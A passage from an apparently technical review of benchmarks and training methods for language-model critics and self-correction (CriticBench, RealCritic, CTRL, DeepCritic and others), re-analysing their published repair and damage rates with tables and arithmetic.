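That leaves the large jump with the human-revised critiques, at least for InternLM2-20B. It probably comes as much from information as from skill. GPT-4 and the annotators knew the correct solution, while the other critics had to work out for themselves what was wrong. A critique written by someone who knew the answer can still point to the right line and suggest the right method after the answer is deleted.

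As a control, Lan and colleagues also asked models to improve answers without any critique. Averaged over the models they tested, 14.4% of the mathematics and programming answers were right after a revision without a critique, 13.0% after a revision based on the model's own critique, and 43.7% after one based on the human-revised critiques. The models' own critiques were therefore no better than having no critique in mathematics and programming, but on the other five tasks they slightly raised the average grade of the revised text, from 5.2 to 5.5.

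The results also depended heavily on the solver. With the same human-revised critiques, GPT-4 got 69.7% of the mathematics and programming answers right, compared with 11.0% for Yi-34B.

### A human audit of verdict matching

CriticBench counts a critique as good if its verdict is right. Tang and colleagues, who later built a benchmark that scores the corrected answer instead, tested that assumption. Using CriticBench's prompts, they had the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique the solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems from CriticBench's MATH subset. Graduate students in science and engineering then rated the critiques.

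The raters read the problem, a correct solution, the solution under review and the critique. They then decided whether one specific complaint about the critique was true. The complaint depended on the solution and the verdict. The critique counted as low quality if the complaint was true and as high quality otherwise.

| Solution | Verdict | Complaint that makes the critique low quality |
|---|---|---|
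| Wrong | Wrong | The analysis misses the real error |
| Right | Right | The analysis claims that a step contains an error |
| Wrong | Right | The analysis contradicts the verdict by pointing out an error |
| Right | Wrong | The analysis contradicts the verdict by confirming every step |

The results, as shares of all critiques, were:

| | High quality | Low quality | Either quality |
|---|---|---|---|
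| Right verdict | 55.3% | 26.0% | 81.3% |
| Wrong verdict | 14.6% | 4.1% | 18.7% |
| Either verdict | 69.9% | 30.1% | 100% |

These percentages can't come from exactly 100 critiques, but they fit 123 critiques divided into 68, 32, 18 and 5, so the raters probably saw more than one solution to some of the problems.

Of the critiques with a right verdict, 68% were of high quality (55.3 out of 81.3), compared with 78% of those with a wrong verdict (14.6 out of 18.7). Taken at face value, a right verdict was no sign of a good critique. The 10-point difference could easily be due to chance, because only about 23 critiques had a wrong verdict.

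However, the two percentages measure different things. Raters called a critique with a wrong verdict "low quality" only if it contradicted itself. If a critic invented an error in a correct solution, explained it and concluded that the solution was wrong, the raters would have to call the critique high quality, even though a solver that followed it would change a right answer to a wrong one. The 78% therefore mostly measures consistency, not the share of misjudgements that came with useful advice.

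The finding about right verdicts still holds despite this problem. Of the critiques that CriticBench would reward, 32% (26.0 out of 81.3) had an analysis that missed the real error or objected to a sound step. The published results combine these two failures, which have different consequences. Missing the real error makes a repair less likely, while an unfounded objection in an otherwise approving critique could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

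Tang and colleagues' table implies that verdict matching would accept 86% of the low-quality critiques in the audit. Of all the critiques, 30.1% were low quality, and 26.0% were low quality but had the right verdict. They summarise the audit as showing that CriticBench wrongly classifies about 30% of low-quality critiques as high quality, but that figure fits the share of accepted critiques that are low quality.

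An example from the same paper, though not from the audit, shows that a correct verdict can come with an unhelpful critique. The problem gives an equation with the same product, (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 2016), on both sides. The task is to erase as few factors as possible so that the remaining equation has no real solutions, with at least one factor left on each side. The solution under review said that 1008 factors must be erased. The critic correctly called this wrong, but it objected only in general terms to the reasoning and mathematics, and its corrected answer, 2, was also wrong.

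That answer is wrong because if a factor such as (x − 5) remains on both sides, x = 5 makes both sides zero and solves the equation. At least one copy of each of the 2016 factors must therefore be removed, so the right answer is 2016. A useful critique would have included this explanation. The critic reached 2016 on its next attempt, after being prompted to reconsider.

In another example, a solver had to find the surface area of a cube with square holes drilled through it. The critic again gave the right verdict, but it also pointed out that six drilled faces make only three holes and that the holes meet in the middle. Its corrected answer, 8640, was right. Verdict matching gives both critiques the same credit.

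### Comparing models and comparing single critiques

The results from CriticBench and the audit are compatible because they concern different questions. CriticBench compares averages across models, so it can show whether models with more accurate verdicts also tend to make better corrections. The audit covered many critiques from one model, which can show whether the critiques with correct verdicts are also the good ones.

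Accurate verdicts can go with sound explanations when we compare critics, even if the two are unrelated within each critic's work. Suppose a weak critic gives the right verdict 60% of the time and a sound explanation 30% of the time, while a strong critic manages 90% and 80%. Suppose also that each critic's explanation is equally likely to be sound whether its verdict is right or wrong. The critic with more accurate verdicts then also gives sound explanations more often, but knowing whether a given critic judged a particular answer correctly doesn't help predict whether its explanation is sound.

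Mixing critiques from several models can hide this. If each of these critics writes 100 critiques, 150 of the verdicts are right, and 90 of those (60%) come with a sound explanation. Of the 50 critiques with a wrong verdict, 20 (40%) have a sound explanation. Right verdicts come with sound explanations more often in the pooled data only because the strong critic wrote more of the critiques with right verdicts.

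General ability probably also accounts for much of the agreement across models. A more capable model judges answers better and solves more problems, so it scores higher on both verdicts and corrections even if neither skill depends on the other. That would explain why generation accuracy predicted correction so well in CriticBench, and why the link with verdicts was much weaker among models of similar strength.

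In CriticBench, Lin and colleagues also recorded which individual questions each model got right in generation, critique and correction. Every model had a substantial group of questions where only its verdict was right. Models also answered and corrected some questions successfully despite giving a wrong verdict. The three sets of questions overlapped more for larger models, so stronger models may show a closer link between verdict and correction than these did.

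A developer choosing between models as different as GPT-4 and Vicuna-7b can probably use verdict scores to find the better critic, but they are a poor way to choose between models as close as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70b-chat. Selecting critiques by whether their verdicts are right, for example to collect training data, is also risky. In the audit, this filter would have kept most of the bad explanations, and about 32% of the remaining critiques would have been low-quality, compared with 30% before filtering.

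It is uncertain how much harm those bad explanations would do, because the audit covered one critic and one subject, and the raters judged only the text; nobody gave the critiques to a solver. Some critiques with a correct verdict but a poor analysis might still have led to a repair. In the division problem from Kumar and colleagues, a general warning about a possible error was enough.

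## RealCritic: scoring a critique by the corrected answer

The human audit had shown that a right verdict can come with a poor explanation. In January 2025, Tang and colleagues published RealCritic, which scores critiques by the corrections they produce rather than by their verdicts. A model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. The critique earns a point if the corrected solution ends in the right answer, regardless of the critique's verdict or wording.

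### Design and results

The benchmark has 2,093 solutions to problems from eight tasks in mathematics and science, and about half of the solutions are wrong. The score is simply accuracy after correction:

score = corrected solutions with the right final answer / all solutions

A model that returned every solution unchanged would score about 50%, which is the baseline. If exactly half of the solutions are wrong, the score equals 50% plus half the difference between the repair rate and the damage rate, so a score of 60% means the repair rate is 20 points higher than the damage rate.

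The critic writes the correction itself, so a good critique can't fail because a weak solver misread it. But the critic's own skill counts towards the score, as in CriticBench.

RealCritic has three modes. In self-critique, a model criticises and corrects its own solutions, and RealCritic compares the result with the model's direct accuracy, which is its score when it answers the problems once without critique. In cross-critique, the model criticises and corrects the fixed set of solutions by other models, and RealCritic compares the result with the 50% baseline. In iterative critique, the model repeats the process over several rounds.

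Self-critique raised average accuracy only for o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, which gained 3.3 points. No other model improved, and the worst lost 5.1 points. In cross-critique, every model beat the baseline, by 5.1 to 15.6 points, and o1-mini again did best. Even after extra rounds, the conventional models could still score lower than when they answered directly.

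Models seem better at correcting other models than at correcting themselves largely because the two tests use different baselines. A model that solves 59% of the problems and always ignores the solution it is given would gain 9 points over the 50% baseline in cross-critique, but nothing in self-critique, where the baseline is its own 59%.

The averages also hide large losses on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics exam questions. A loss on a hard task need not mean that the critiques were misleading, because in cross-critique a model that solves each problem afresh falls below the 50% baseline on any task where it would answer fewer than half of the questions correctly on its own.

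Tang and colleagues also report the shares of all solutions that were repaired and damaged in each task. One of the figures for ARC, a set of school science questions, is 25.85% (68 of 263). If half of the solutions were wrong to begin with, a repair share of that size would mean the critic had fixed about half of the errors.

### Did the critics criticise, or solve the problem again?

A critic that ignores the given solution and solves the problem itself gets a score equal to its direct accuracy. Comparing a model's critique score with its direct accuracy is therefore a simple test of whether critiquing added anything.

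| | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Direct accuracy | 58.6% | 59.3% |
| Cross-critique score | 55.1% | 65.6% |
| Difference from the 50% baseline | +5.1 | +15.6 |
| Difference from direct accuracy | −3.5 | +6.3 |

GPT-4o gained 5.1 points over the baseline when it critiqued the solutions, but it would have gained 8.6 by answering the problems itself without seeing the solutions. Its gain is therefore no evidence that it can criticise, and reading the solutions seems to have lowered its score.

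The result for o1-mini is more favourable to the benchmark. Its direct accuracy is almost the same as GPT-4o's, but its cross-critique score is 10.5 points higher. A difference in problem-solving skill, at least as the direct scores measure it, can't explain that gap, so o1-mini must have gained something from the given solutions, though it's hard to say how much. If a model's errors were unrelated to those in the solutions, at least one of the two answers, its own or the given one, would be right about 80% of the time, and an ideal judge could choose it. Both models scored far below that, but 80% is an overestimate because different models tend to fail on the same hard problems.

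Tang and colleagues anticipated the objection and tuned the prompt so that models would assess the given solution before correcting it. They then checked 100 outputs and found that 98% followed the required format. This shows that the models nearly always wrote a critique, but not that the correction depended on it. A model could pass the format check by working out its own answer, noting where the given solution differs, and presenting the difference as a critique. An appendix describes a test with only wrong solutions, but that doesn't rule this out either, since a model that solves the problems afresh would still score as well as it does when answering them directly.

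How the critic reached the corrected answer probably doesn't matter to someone who only wants right answers, although that person should then compare the critic with a single direct call to the same model. It matters a great deal for scalable oversight, where the hope is that a critic can help with work it could not have done itself. A score that mostly reflects the critic's own solutions is little evidence of whether it can.

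In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) ran the comparison on a much larger scale. They formed 48 pairs from 12 open-weight models and had each model in a pair review the other's answers, giving 96 reviewer-author combinations. The reviewer read the question and the full answer, then kept or corrected the answer, much as in RealCritic's cross-critique. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning, and programs graded all the answers.

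In one mathematics pair, Qwen3-8B reviewed answers by Llama-3.1-8B and raised their accuracy by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B alone scored 6.4 points higher than the reviewed answers. This shortfall was typical when the stronger model reviewed the weaker one. The result was on average 3.1 points below what the stronger model scored alone, close to GPT-4o's 3.5-point shortfall in RealCritic. Only 9 of the 96 combinations beat the stronger model, and in 8 of those the weaker model was the reviewer.

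Zhang and Shrestha also sorted the questions by which model could answer them alone. When the stronger model reviewed, the average gain over the original answers was 7.6 points. Questions that only the reviewer could solve contributed 8.4 points, and the reviewer lost 1.8 points on questions that only the author could solve. The remaining 0.9 came from questions where both models had been right or both wrong. Zhang and Shrestha call the 8.4-point contribution "capability transfer" and conclude that it accounts for almost all of the gain. The label describes only the outcome, so a reviewer that found an error by careful checking would still count as transferring its own ability if it could also have solved the question alone.

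If the stronger reviewers had only re-solved the questions, they would have matched their own direct accuracy, but they fell below it. They seem to have followed the answer they were reviewing. On questions that the reviewer could solve alone but the author got wrong, stronger reviewers gave the right final answer only 40% of the time, and weaker reviewers 17%. One question asked how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, and there are 11 of them. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B got 11 on its own, but as a reviewer it wrote down the correct limit of 31, copied Llama's list ending at 29, and also answered 10.

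When reviewers saw their own answers instead, they kept more than 90% of these right answers, so a second look alone doesn't have this effect. Asking them to commit to an answer before reviewing didn't help. They kept 55% of their right answers, compared with 61% with the ordinary prompt.

These models were small or medium-sized, and nearly all of them ran without extended reasoning. In two mathematics tests with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B still scored about 3 points lower as a reviewer than when it answered directly. Zhang and Shrestha also cite a coding test in which Claude reviewed programs by Codex, another coding model. The pass rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7%, but Claude working alone scored 91.4%.

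A critic's score can thus be too high because it includes the critic's own skill at solving the problem, or too low because the given answer makes the critic less accurate. Reporting direct accuracy next to the corrected score, as RealCritic's tables allow, at least shows both effects. Having a separate model write the corrected answer would also help, because the critic could then affect the score only through its critique, although the critique could still contain the whole solution.

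### The odd direct score of o1-mini

The case for o1-mini depends on its direct accuracy, but its direct score on ARC looks wrong. It answered 68.1% of the questions correctly (179 of 263), which is low for a strong reasoning model on school science. After self-critique, it scored 87.5% (230 of 263).

Most of o1-mini's 3.3-point average gain from self-critique comes from one task, ARC. ARC makes up about an eighth of the benchmark, by number of tasks or of solutions, so its 19.4-point rise adds about 2.4 points to the average. On the other seven tasks, the average gain was only about 1 point.

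One possible explanation is the answer format. The prompt for direct answers asks the model to put its final answer in a box. If o1-mini often gave the right option without the box, an automatic grader might have marked it wrong, and a second pass that only added the box would then count as a correction. This is an inference, since the appendices don't describe how the grader treated right answers in the wrong format, or whether such repairs counted. Alternatively, the ARC questions in the benchmark may be harder than average, and o1-mini may really have fixed its mistakes.

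If the format caused the whole difference, o1-mini's direct accuracy would be about 61.7% instead of 59.3%. Its gain from cross-critique over solving directly would shrink from 6.3 points to about 3.9, and its gain from self-critique from 3.3 to about 0.9. It would still be ahead of GPT-4o on both measures.

Similar problems occur in other experiments. Zhang checked the records of Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the 1,319 GSM8K questions and found that the limit on reasoning length had cut off 650 of its first attempts. Any repairs among those answers may come from extra time to think and have little to do with spotting a mistake. Another model, OLMo-3-7B, had 533 right answers both before and after revision. In 432 cases, however, the model had given no clear decision and the software kept the old answer by default, so the unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the model was cautious.

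### Self-correction in newer models

The models in RealCritic all date from 2024 or earlier. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 problems from 11 fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist, with about ten criteria on average, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets every criterion.

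The models could revise their answers up to four times. In one setting, they got no feedback and could stop when they judged the answer good enough. In the other, they received the criteria that their last answer had failed.

| | First answer | Fifth answer, no feedback | Fifth answer, told the failed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
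| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

Without feedback, the changes across the 34 models ranged from −2.5 to +2.6 points, similar to the range in RealCritic. Most of the models with larger gains were commercial reasoning models, so o1-mini's advantage may have been an early sign of a real but small difference.

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often fix an answer but can't identify what needs fixing. To test this, they gave two models the full checklist without saying which criteria the answer had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% with the checklist and 31.3% without it. When models got feedback on only half of the criteria, they fixed those points and made little progress on the rest.

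However, as with the human-revised critiques in CriticEval, some of the gain comes from information about the answer, because Lee's team wrote most of the checklists from reference answers. An essay can also miss a criterion because the question didn't make clear that the examiner wanted it, which leaves the model no error to detect. The 98.4% is therefore better read as an upper limit for feedback from someone who knows the answer than as a measure of the model's hidden ability to correct itself.

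*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, which found that a Claude model corrected more errors than it detected, measured detection and correction separately. The most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, which the paper calls an "accuracy-correction paradox". DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of 500 grade-school problems and corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 solved 66% and corrected 26.8%. Detection didn't predict correction either. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors, far more than the other two models, but corrected no larger a share than Claude did.

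The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. This is plausible, since a strong model already gets the easy problems right. But the paradox could be due to chance, because DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected 5 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. The study also asked for corrections only to wrong answers, so it did not measure how often correction damages a right answer.

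With up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, GPT-3.5's correction rate rose to 68% and Claude's to 61%. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* attributes Claude's improvement to repeated re-solving, because Claude had detected few errors.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* compared self-revision with a fresh attempt on multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning. The five main models, which included DeepSeek-R1, changed wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors. But over ten runs, none of the five did significantly better by revising than by answering again, and one did slightly worse. Human annotators who followed the same instructions improved from 83% to 88% on average. Two later models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern as the five main models.

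*RefCritic* (2025) makes a similar comparison for competition mathematics, with a majority vote over many attempts as the control. Strong models that criticised their own solutions gained little or nothing over the vote. A smaller model trained as a critic did better, but with 32 attempts per problem it raised the reasoning model QwQ's score only 1.5 points above the vote.

The best evidence for self-correction comes from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They tested five models on tasks ranging from logic puzzles to word games, and revision raised the pooled score on every benchmark. The gains were largest on SAT problems, where the model must find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are easy to check even though they are hard to find. Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from 97% to 100%.

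The last two columns below, calculated from the published shares, show how much the second answer depended on the first.

| | Right before | Right after | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 100% | 74% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 65.0% | 94% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 20.0% | 37% | 17% |
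| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 35.4% | 73% | 16% |

On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, Claude Haiku kept only 23% of its right answers. Judging by the percentages, there were about 200 questions, so this is 5 answers out of 22. If a model's second answer were unrelated to its first, it would keep right answers about as often as it repaired wrong ones, with some difference because easy questions are easier both times. Haiku's HLE results are close to that. On SAT, it kept every right answer and repaired three quarters of the wrong ones, which looks like real checking.

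Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a plain retry, so part of the improvement, especially on HLE, may come from a second attempt. The low damage on SAT is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that self-correction works, even without outside help, when a model can test its answer against explicit conditions.

Two studies from late 2026 cover much newer models. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose between designs for systems that run language models. The models could consult a simulator with a deliberate flaw, which changed the simulator's recommendation on half of the problems and left it correct on the other half. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did well on both kinds of problem, but most of the models often chose badly even when they had identified the flaw.

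This complicates the idea of a false alarm, because a critic can point out a genuine fault that makes no difference to the answer, and a solver that acts on it may still abandon a right choice. When Hwang and colleagues asked the models to review their choices, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and spoiled 10 right ones. Terra, another OpenAI model, corrected 17 and spoiled 15.

*SciΠvot* (2026) tests judgement at turning points in research projects. Five models reconsidered their answers twice without being told whether they had been right. In the first review they corrected 422 errors and introduced 302, and in the second they corrected 264 and introduced 305. Terra's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 52.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.7% after the second.

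## CTRL: a coding critic whose verdicts improved before its corrections did

In RealCritic, the critic wrote the corrected answer itself, so its score included its own skill at the task. CTRL ("Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning", February 2025) trains a critic of competitive programming and leaves the corrections to a solver that stays fixed. Xie and colleagues scored the critic's verdicts and the solver's revised programs before training, after fine-tuning, and after the reinforcement learning that followed. Fine-tuning improved the verdicts, but the corrections improved only with reinforcement learning.

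### The two stages of training

The solver was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open 32-billion-parameter model for programming, and the critic started as a copy of it. Each critique contained an analysis of the program, suggestions for improving it, and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The training set had 18,820 problems from programming competitions.

In the first stage, the model was shown test results when it wrote critiques. The solver wrote a program, a sandbox ran it against the problem's tests, and a template turned the result into a hint. If the program passed, the hint was to give short, positive feedback. If it failed every test, the hint was to ask for a fresh start. For a partial failure, the hint included an input, the expected output and the actual output, and for a crash it included the error message. Xie and colleagues told the model not to mention the hint and discarded critiques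 that did. They then fine-tuned the critic to produce the remaining critiques from the problem and program alone. This stage did not take into account whether a solver could use the critiques.

In the second stage, the critic writes eight critiques of the same program, and the solver makes one revision of the program from each. A critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns each reward into a score by subtracting the average of the eight rewards and dividing by their standard deviation. If two of the eight revisions pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two successful critiques score +1.73 and the other six score −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the critic gets no training signal from that program.

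CTRL does not reward the critic for a correct verdict alone. A false alarm can still lose the critic its reward, because the solver may break a correct program while revising it, and the program will then fail the tests. Xi and colleagues, who later used CTRL as a baseline, added a direct reward for correct verdicts.

### Verdicts and corrections side by side

The main test was CodeContests, a set of competition problems from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). Xie and colleagues averaged over five runs on its 165 test problems, for a total of 825 programs, and their percentages all convert to whole numbers of programs. On its first attempt, the solver got 65 of the 825 right.

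| Critic | Macro F1 of verdicts | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 65 (7.88%) |
| Untrained | 61.19% | 19 | 15 | 69 (8.36%) |
| Fine-tuned | 68.55% | 29 | 25 | 69 (8.36%) |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 69.10% | 39 | 7 | 97 (11.76%) |
| GPT-4o | – | 40 | 17 | 88 (10.67%) |

The published changes are shares of all programs. As a share of the 65 programs that were right at first, the spoiled programs come to 23% with the untrained critic, 38% after fine-tuning and 11% after reinforcement learning. Of the 760 wrong programs, only 2.5%, 3.8% and 5.1% were repaired.

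Fine-tuning raised macro F1 by more than 7 points. The solver then repaired ten more programs but also broke ten more that had been correct, so accuracy after revision didn't change. Reinforcement learning barely changed F1 but led to 28 more correct programs after revision, 18 of them because the solver broke fewer. GPT-4o's critiques led to one more repair than those of CTRL's final critic, which came out ahead only because the solver broke fewer correct programs when using its critiques.

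The damage rates are rough because they are based on 13 correct programs per run, many of them presumably for the same problems. There was also no comparison in which the solver retried without a critique. The solver wrote its first programs with some randomness and its revisions with none, which might have helped the revisions a little regardless of the critique. This would not explain the differences between critics, since all the revisions used the same setting.

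### Why better verdicts did more damage

Xie and colleagues also report F1 separately for programs that passed their tests and programs that failed, and the two columns are almost certainly swapped. As printed, the fine-tuned critic has an F1 of 95.54% for "Passed" and 41.26% for "Failed". Let e be the share of all programs that get an incorrect verdict, and T the share that belong to a given class and get a correct one. The F1 for that class is 2T/(2T + e), which rearranges to

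T = e × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1)).

The two T values and e must add up to 1, so e is 8.3%, and T is 88.8% for the class with the high F1 and 2.9% for the other. The printed table therefore implies that at least 88.8% of the programs passed, but the solver's pass rate was 7.88%.

The verdict test may have used a different set of programs, which could explain that mismatch, but the damage is harder to explain. According to the printed figures, the critic objected to at most 9% of the correct programs. The procedure stops when the critic approves a program, so the solver could hardly have spoiled 38% of the correct ones. Swapping the columns would not change macro F1.

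With the columns swapped back, the same arithmetic gives the rest of the verdict table. Right programs are 7.9% of the total. The fine-tuned critic correctly approved 2.9% and raised false alarms on the other 5.0%, or 63% of all right programs. The estimates below assume that the programs the critics judged passed at the solver's usual rate. The last two rows combine these estimates with the repairs and damage.

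| | Untrained | Fine-tuned | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 80% | 92% | 88% |
| Wrong programs flagged | 81% | 96% | 90% |
| Right programs flagged | 34% | 63% | 37% |
| Flagged wrong programs fixed | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Flagged right programs spoiled | 68% | 61% | 29% |

Fine-tuning made the critic reject more programs, on a test where 92.1% of the programs are wrong. Its accuracy afterward was 91.7%, slightly below what it would get by rejecting everything. A critic that rejected everything would have a macro F1 of only 48%, but the fine-tuned critic's macro F1 still rose as it rejected more. It approved a smaller share of the correct programs, but this was outweighed by a rise in the share of its approvals that were correct, from 23% to 47%.

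The two kinds of mistake affect net gain very differently here. Approving a wrong program loses a 4% chance of repairing it, while rejecting a right one creates a 61% chance of damaging it. Under the threshold derived earlier, b/(g + b), the fine-tuned critic should have objected only when it was at least 94% sure of an error. Reinforcement learning moved the critic in that direction by making it approve more programs. Its verdict accuracy fell by about 4 points while its corrections improved.

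Fewer false alarms explain only part of the drop in damage. If the solver had still spoiled 61% of the right programs that the critic flagged, it would have spoiled about 15 instead of 7. The critiques must also have become less harmful, or easier to ignore when a program was already right. One possible reason, which nobody seems to have checked, is that the fine-tuned critic had learned from the hints to ask for a fresh start, which is bad advice for a working program on a problem the solver rarely gets right.

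In Tanveer's experiment, self-review did little damage because the solver ignored most of the false alarms. The solver doesn't seem to have ignored CTRL's critiques in general, because they led to larger rewrites than self-critique did. On a scale where identical programs score 1, the average similarity between the original and revised program was 0.31 with CTRL and 0.48 with self-critique. But most of those programs were wrong at first, so we can't tell much from the averages about how the solver treated the correct ones.

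The gains from training were less consistent elsewhere. With GPT-4o as the solver, CTRL raised accuracy on CodeContests from 20.61% to 23.03%, higher than GPT-4o reached with its own critiques. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer programming problems, GPT-4o reached 33.39% with CTRL but 35.36% with the untrained critic. When Qwen2.5-Coder was the solver on LiveCodeBench, CTRL did better than the untrained critic, but 16.6% of the revised programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

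### Damage over repeated rounds

Xie and colleagues model repeated revision as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The state is whether the program is correct, and the repair and damage rates stay the same from round to round. Accuracy therefore settles at the limit given earlier, the repair rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

In their simulation, the weak critic has a repair rate of 15% and a damage rate of 30%, which gives a long-run accuracy of 0.15/0.45, or 33%. The strong critic has rates of 30% and 10%, which give 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Starting from 10%, accuracy after five rounds is already 32% with the weak critic and 70% with the strong one. The long-run figure doesn't depend on the starting point, so a solver that began at 78% would fall towards 33% with the weak critic.

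Real critics showed the same tendency on MBPP+, a set of basic Python problems that the solver mostly gets right. These are its accuracies after one and five rounds:

| Critic | CodeContests, one round | CodeContests, five rounds | MBPP+, one round | MBPP+, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | 7.88% | 77.83% | 77.83% |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 9.21% | 77.83% | 76.03% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 12.48% | 77.46% | 74.60% |
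| CTRL | 11.76% | 16.24% | 78.84% | 78.68% |

With GPT-4o as critic on MBPP+, the share of all programs that the solver repaired grew only from 3.8% to 4.3% between the first and fifth rounds, while the share it spoiled grew from 4.2% to 7.6%. Yet GPT-4o was a better critic on MBPP+ than on CodeContests. After five rounds, the solver had repaired about 20% of its wrong programs and spoiled 10% of its right ones on MBPP+, compared with 8% and 31% on CodeContests. The solver still ended with more correct programs on CodeContests because 92% of its programs there were wrong to begin with.

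The Markov chain overestimates accuracy with these critics if their first-round rates are held constant. For CTRL on CodeContests, it predicts 22% after five rounds, but the result was 16%. For GPT-4o on MBPP+, it predicts that accuracy will never fall below about 76%, but it fell to 74.6%. The rates must have worsened after the first round. Some worsening is expected because the solver repairs the easiest errors first. The stopping rule also leaves unchanged any wrong program that the critic approves.

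*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* found that constant rates fit five rounds of self-correction well across eight models. Its models revised their answers after seeing the question again, without a written critique, and the need to write one may partly explain the difference. A reviewer that must find something tends to invent problems once the obvious ones are gone. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round of review raised the number of real errors found per item from 2.64 to 3.03 and the number of false ones from 5.23 to 8.47, or about eight new false findings for each new real one.

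Later rounds don't always lower accuracy. In *SEPAL* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three solver-critic pairs revised their answers separately for four rounds and then voted on the final answer. Averaged over five small models and five question sets, the first round changed 6.5% of all answers from wrong to right and 3.2% from right to wrong. By the fourth round, the figures were 7.8% and 4.1%, so the last three rounds added only 0.4 percentage points to accuracy. Those rounds raised accuracy on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no reading questions, and lowered it on BBH, which has harder reasoning tasks.

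Ren and colleagues trained their critics to prefer feedback that more often led to correct revisions, much as CTRL does. Feedback from untrained critics had already raised accuracy by 3.4 points, and training the critics added only 0.6. The large effect of correction-based training on CodeContests may therefore not carry over to other tasks. They ran each configuration only once, so the 0.6-point gain is uncertain.

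Newer models also lose accuracy between rounds. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), 9 of 11 configurations did so at least once in four rounds, though the drops were often temporary. For example, GPT-5.4's accuracy on GPQA was 87.9% after the first round, then 94.4%, 93.9% and 94.9%.

### DeepCritic: training on labelled errors

In *DeepCritic* (May 2025), Yang, Chen and colleagues trained a mathematics critic only to find errors, and its critiques still improved the solvers' revisions. This is evidence that better verdicts can help a solver, although one might conclude from CTRL's fine-tuned critic that they are of little use.

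Yang's team trained DeepCritic without a solver, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model. A larger model first wrote about 4,500 long critiques of solutions whose steps people had labelled right or wrong. It assessed each step, then critiqued that assessment, often by a different method, and merged the two. The team kept only the critiques whose final judgements matched the labels and fine-tuned the small model on them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the critic received a reward of 1 for naming the first wrong step, or for correctly saying that there was none, and 0 otherwise.

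DeepCritic reports F1, the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A critic is credited for a wrong solution only if it identifies the first faulty step. Average F1 across six test sets rose from 34.1% before training to 54.1% after fine-tuning and 67.1% after reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues then had two solvers revise the solutions each critic rejected. The results below are for MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

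| Solver | Critic | Repaired | Spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | – | – | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 13 | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepCritic | 23 | 7 | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | – | – | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 12 | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | DeepCritic | 35 | 10 | 82.0% |

The untrained critic lowered both solvers' accuracy, and the trained one raised it. On 60 problems from AIME, a harder competition, DeepCritic also did better than the untrained critic, but only by one or two answers.

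The difference from CTRL's first stage probably arose because DeepCritic's verdicts improved on wrong solutions and barely changed on right ones. On competition problems from the same source as MATH500, training raised the share of wrong solutions in which the critic found the first error from 23% to 64%. The share of right solutions it approved fell only from 86% to 84%. By the formula for net gain, a critic that flags more errors without raising more false alarms should help, unless its advice gets worse. CTRL's fine-tuned critic had nearly doubled its false alarms. DeepCritic's reward also required it to locate the error, which is more useful to a solver than a bare "incorrect".

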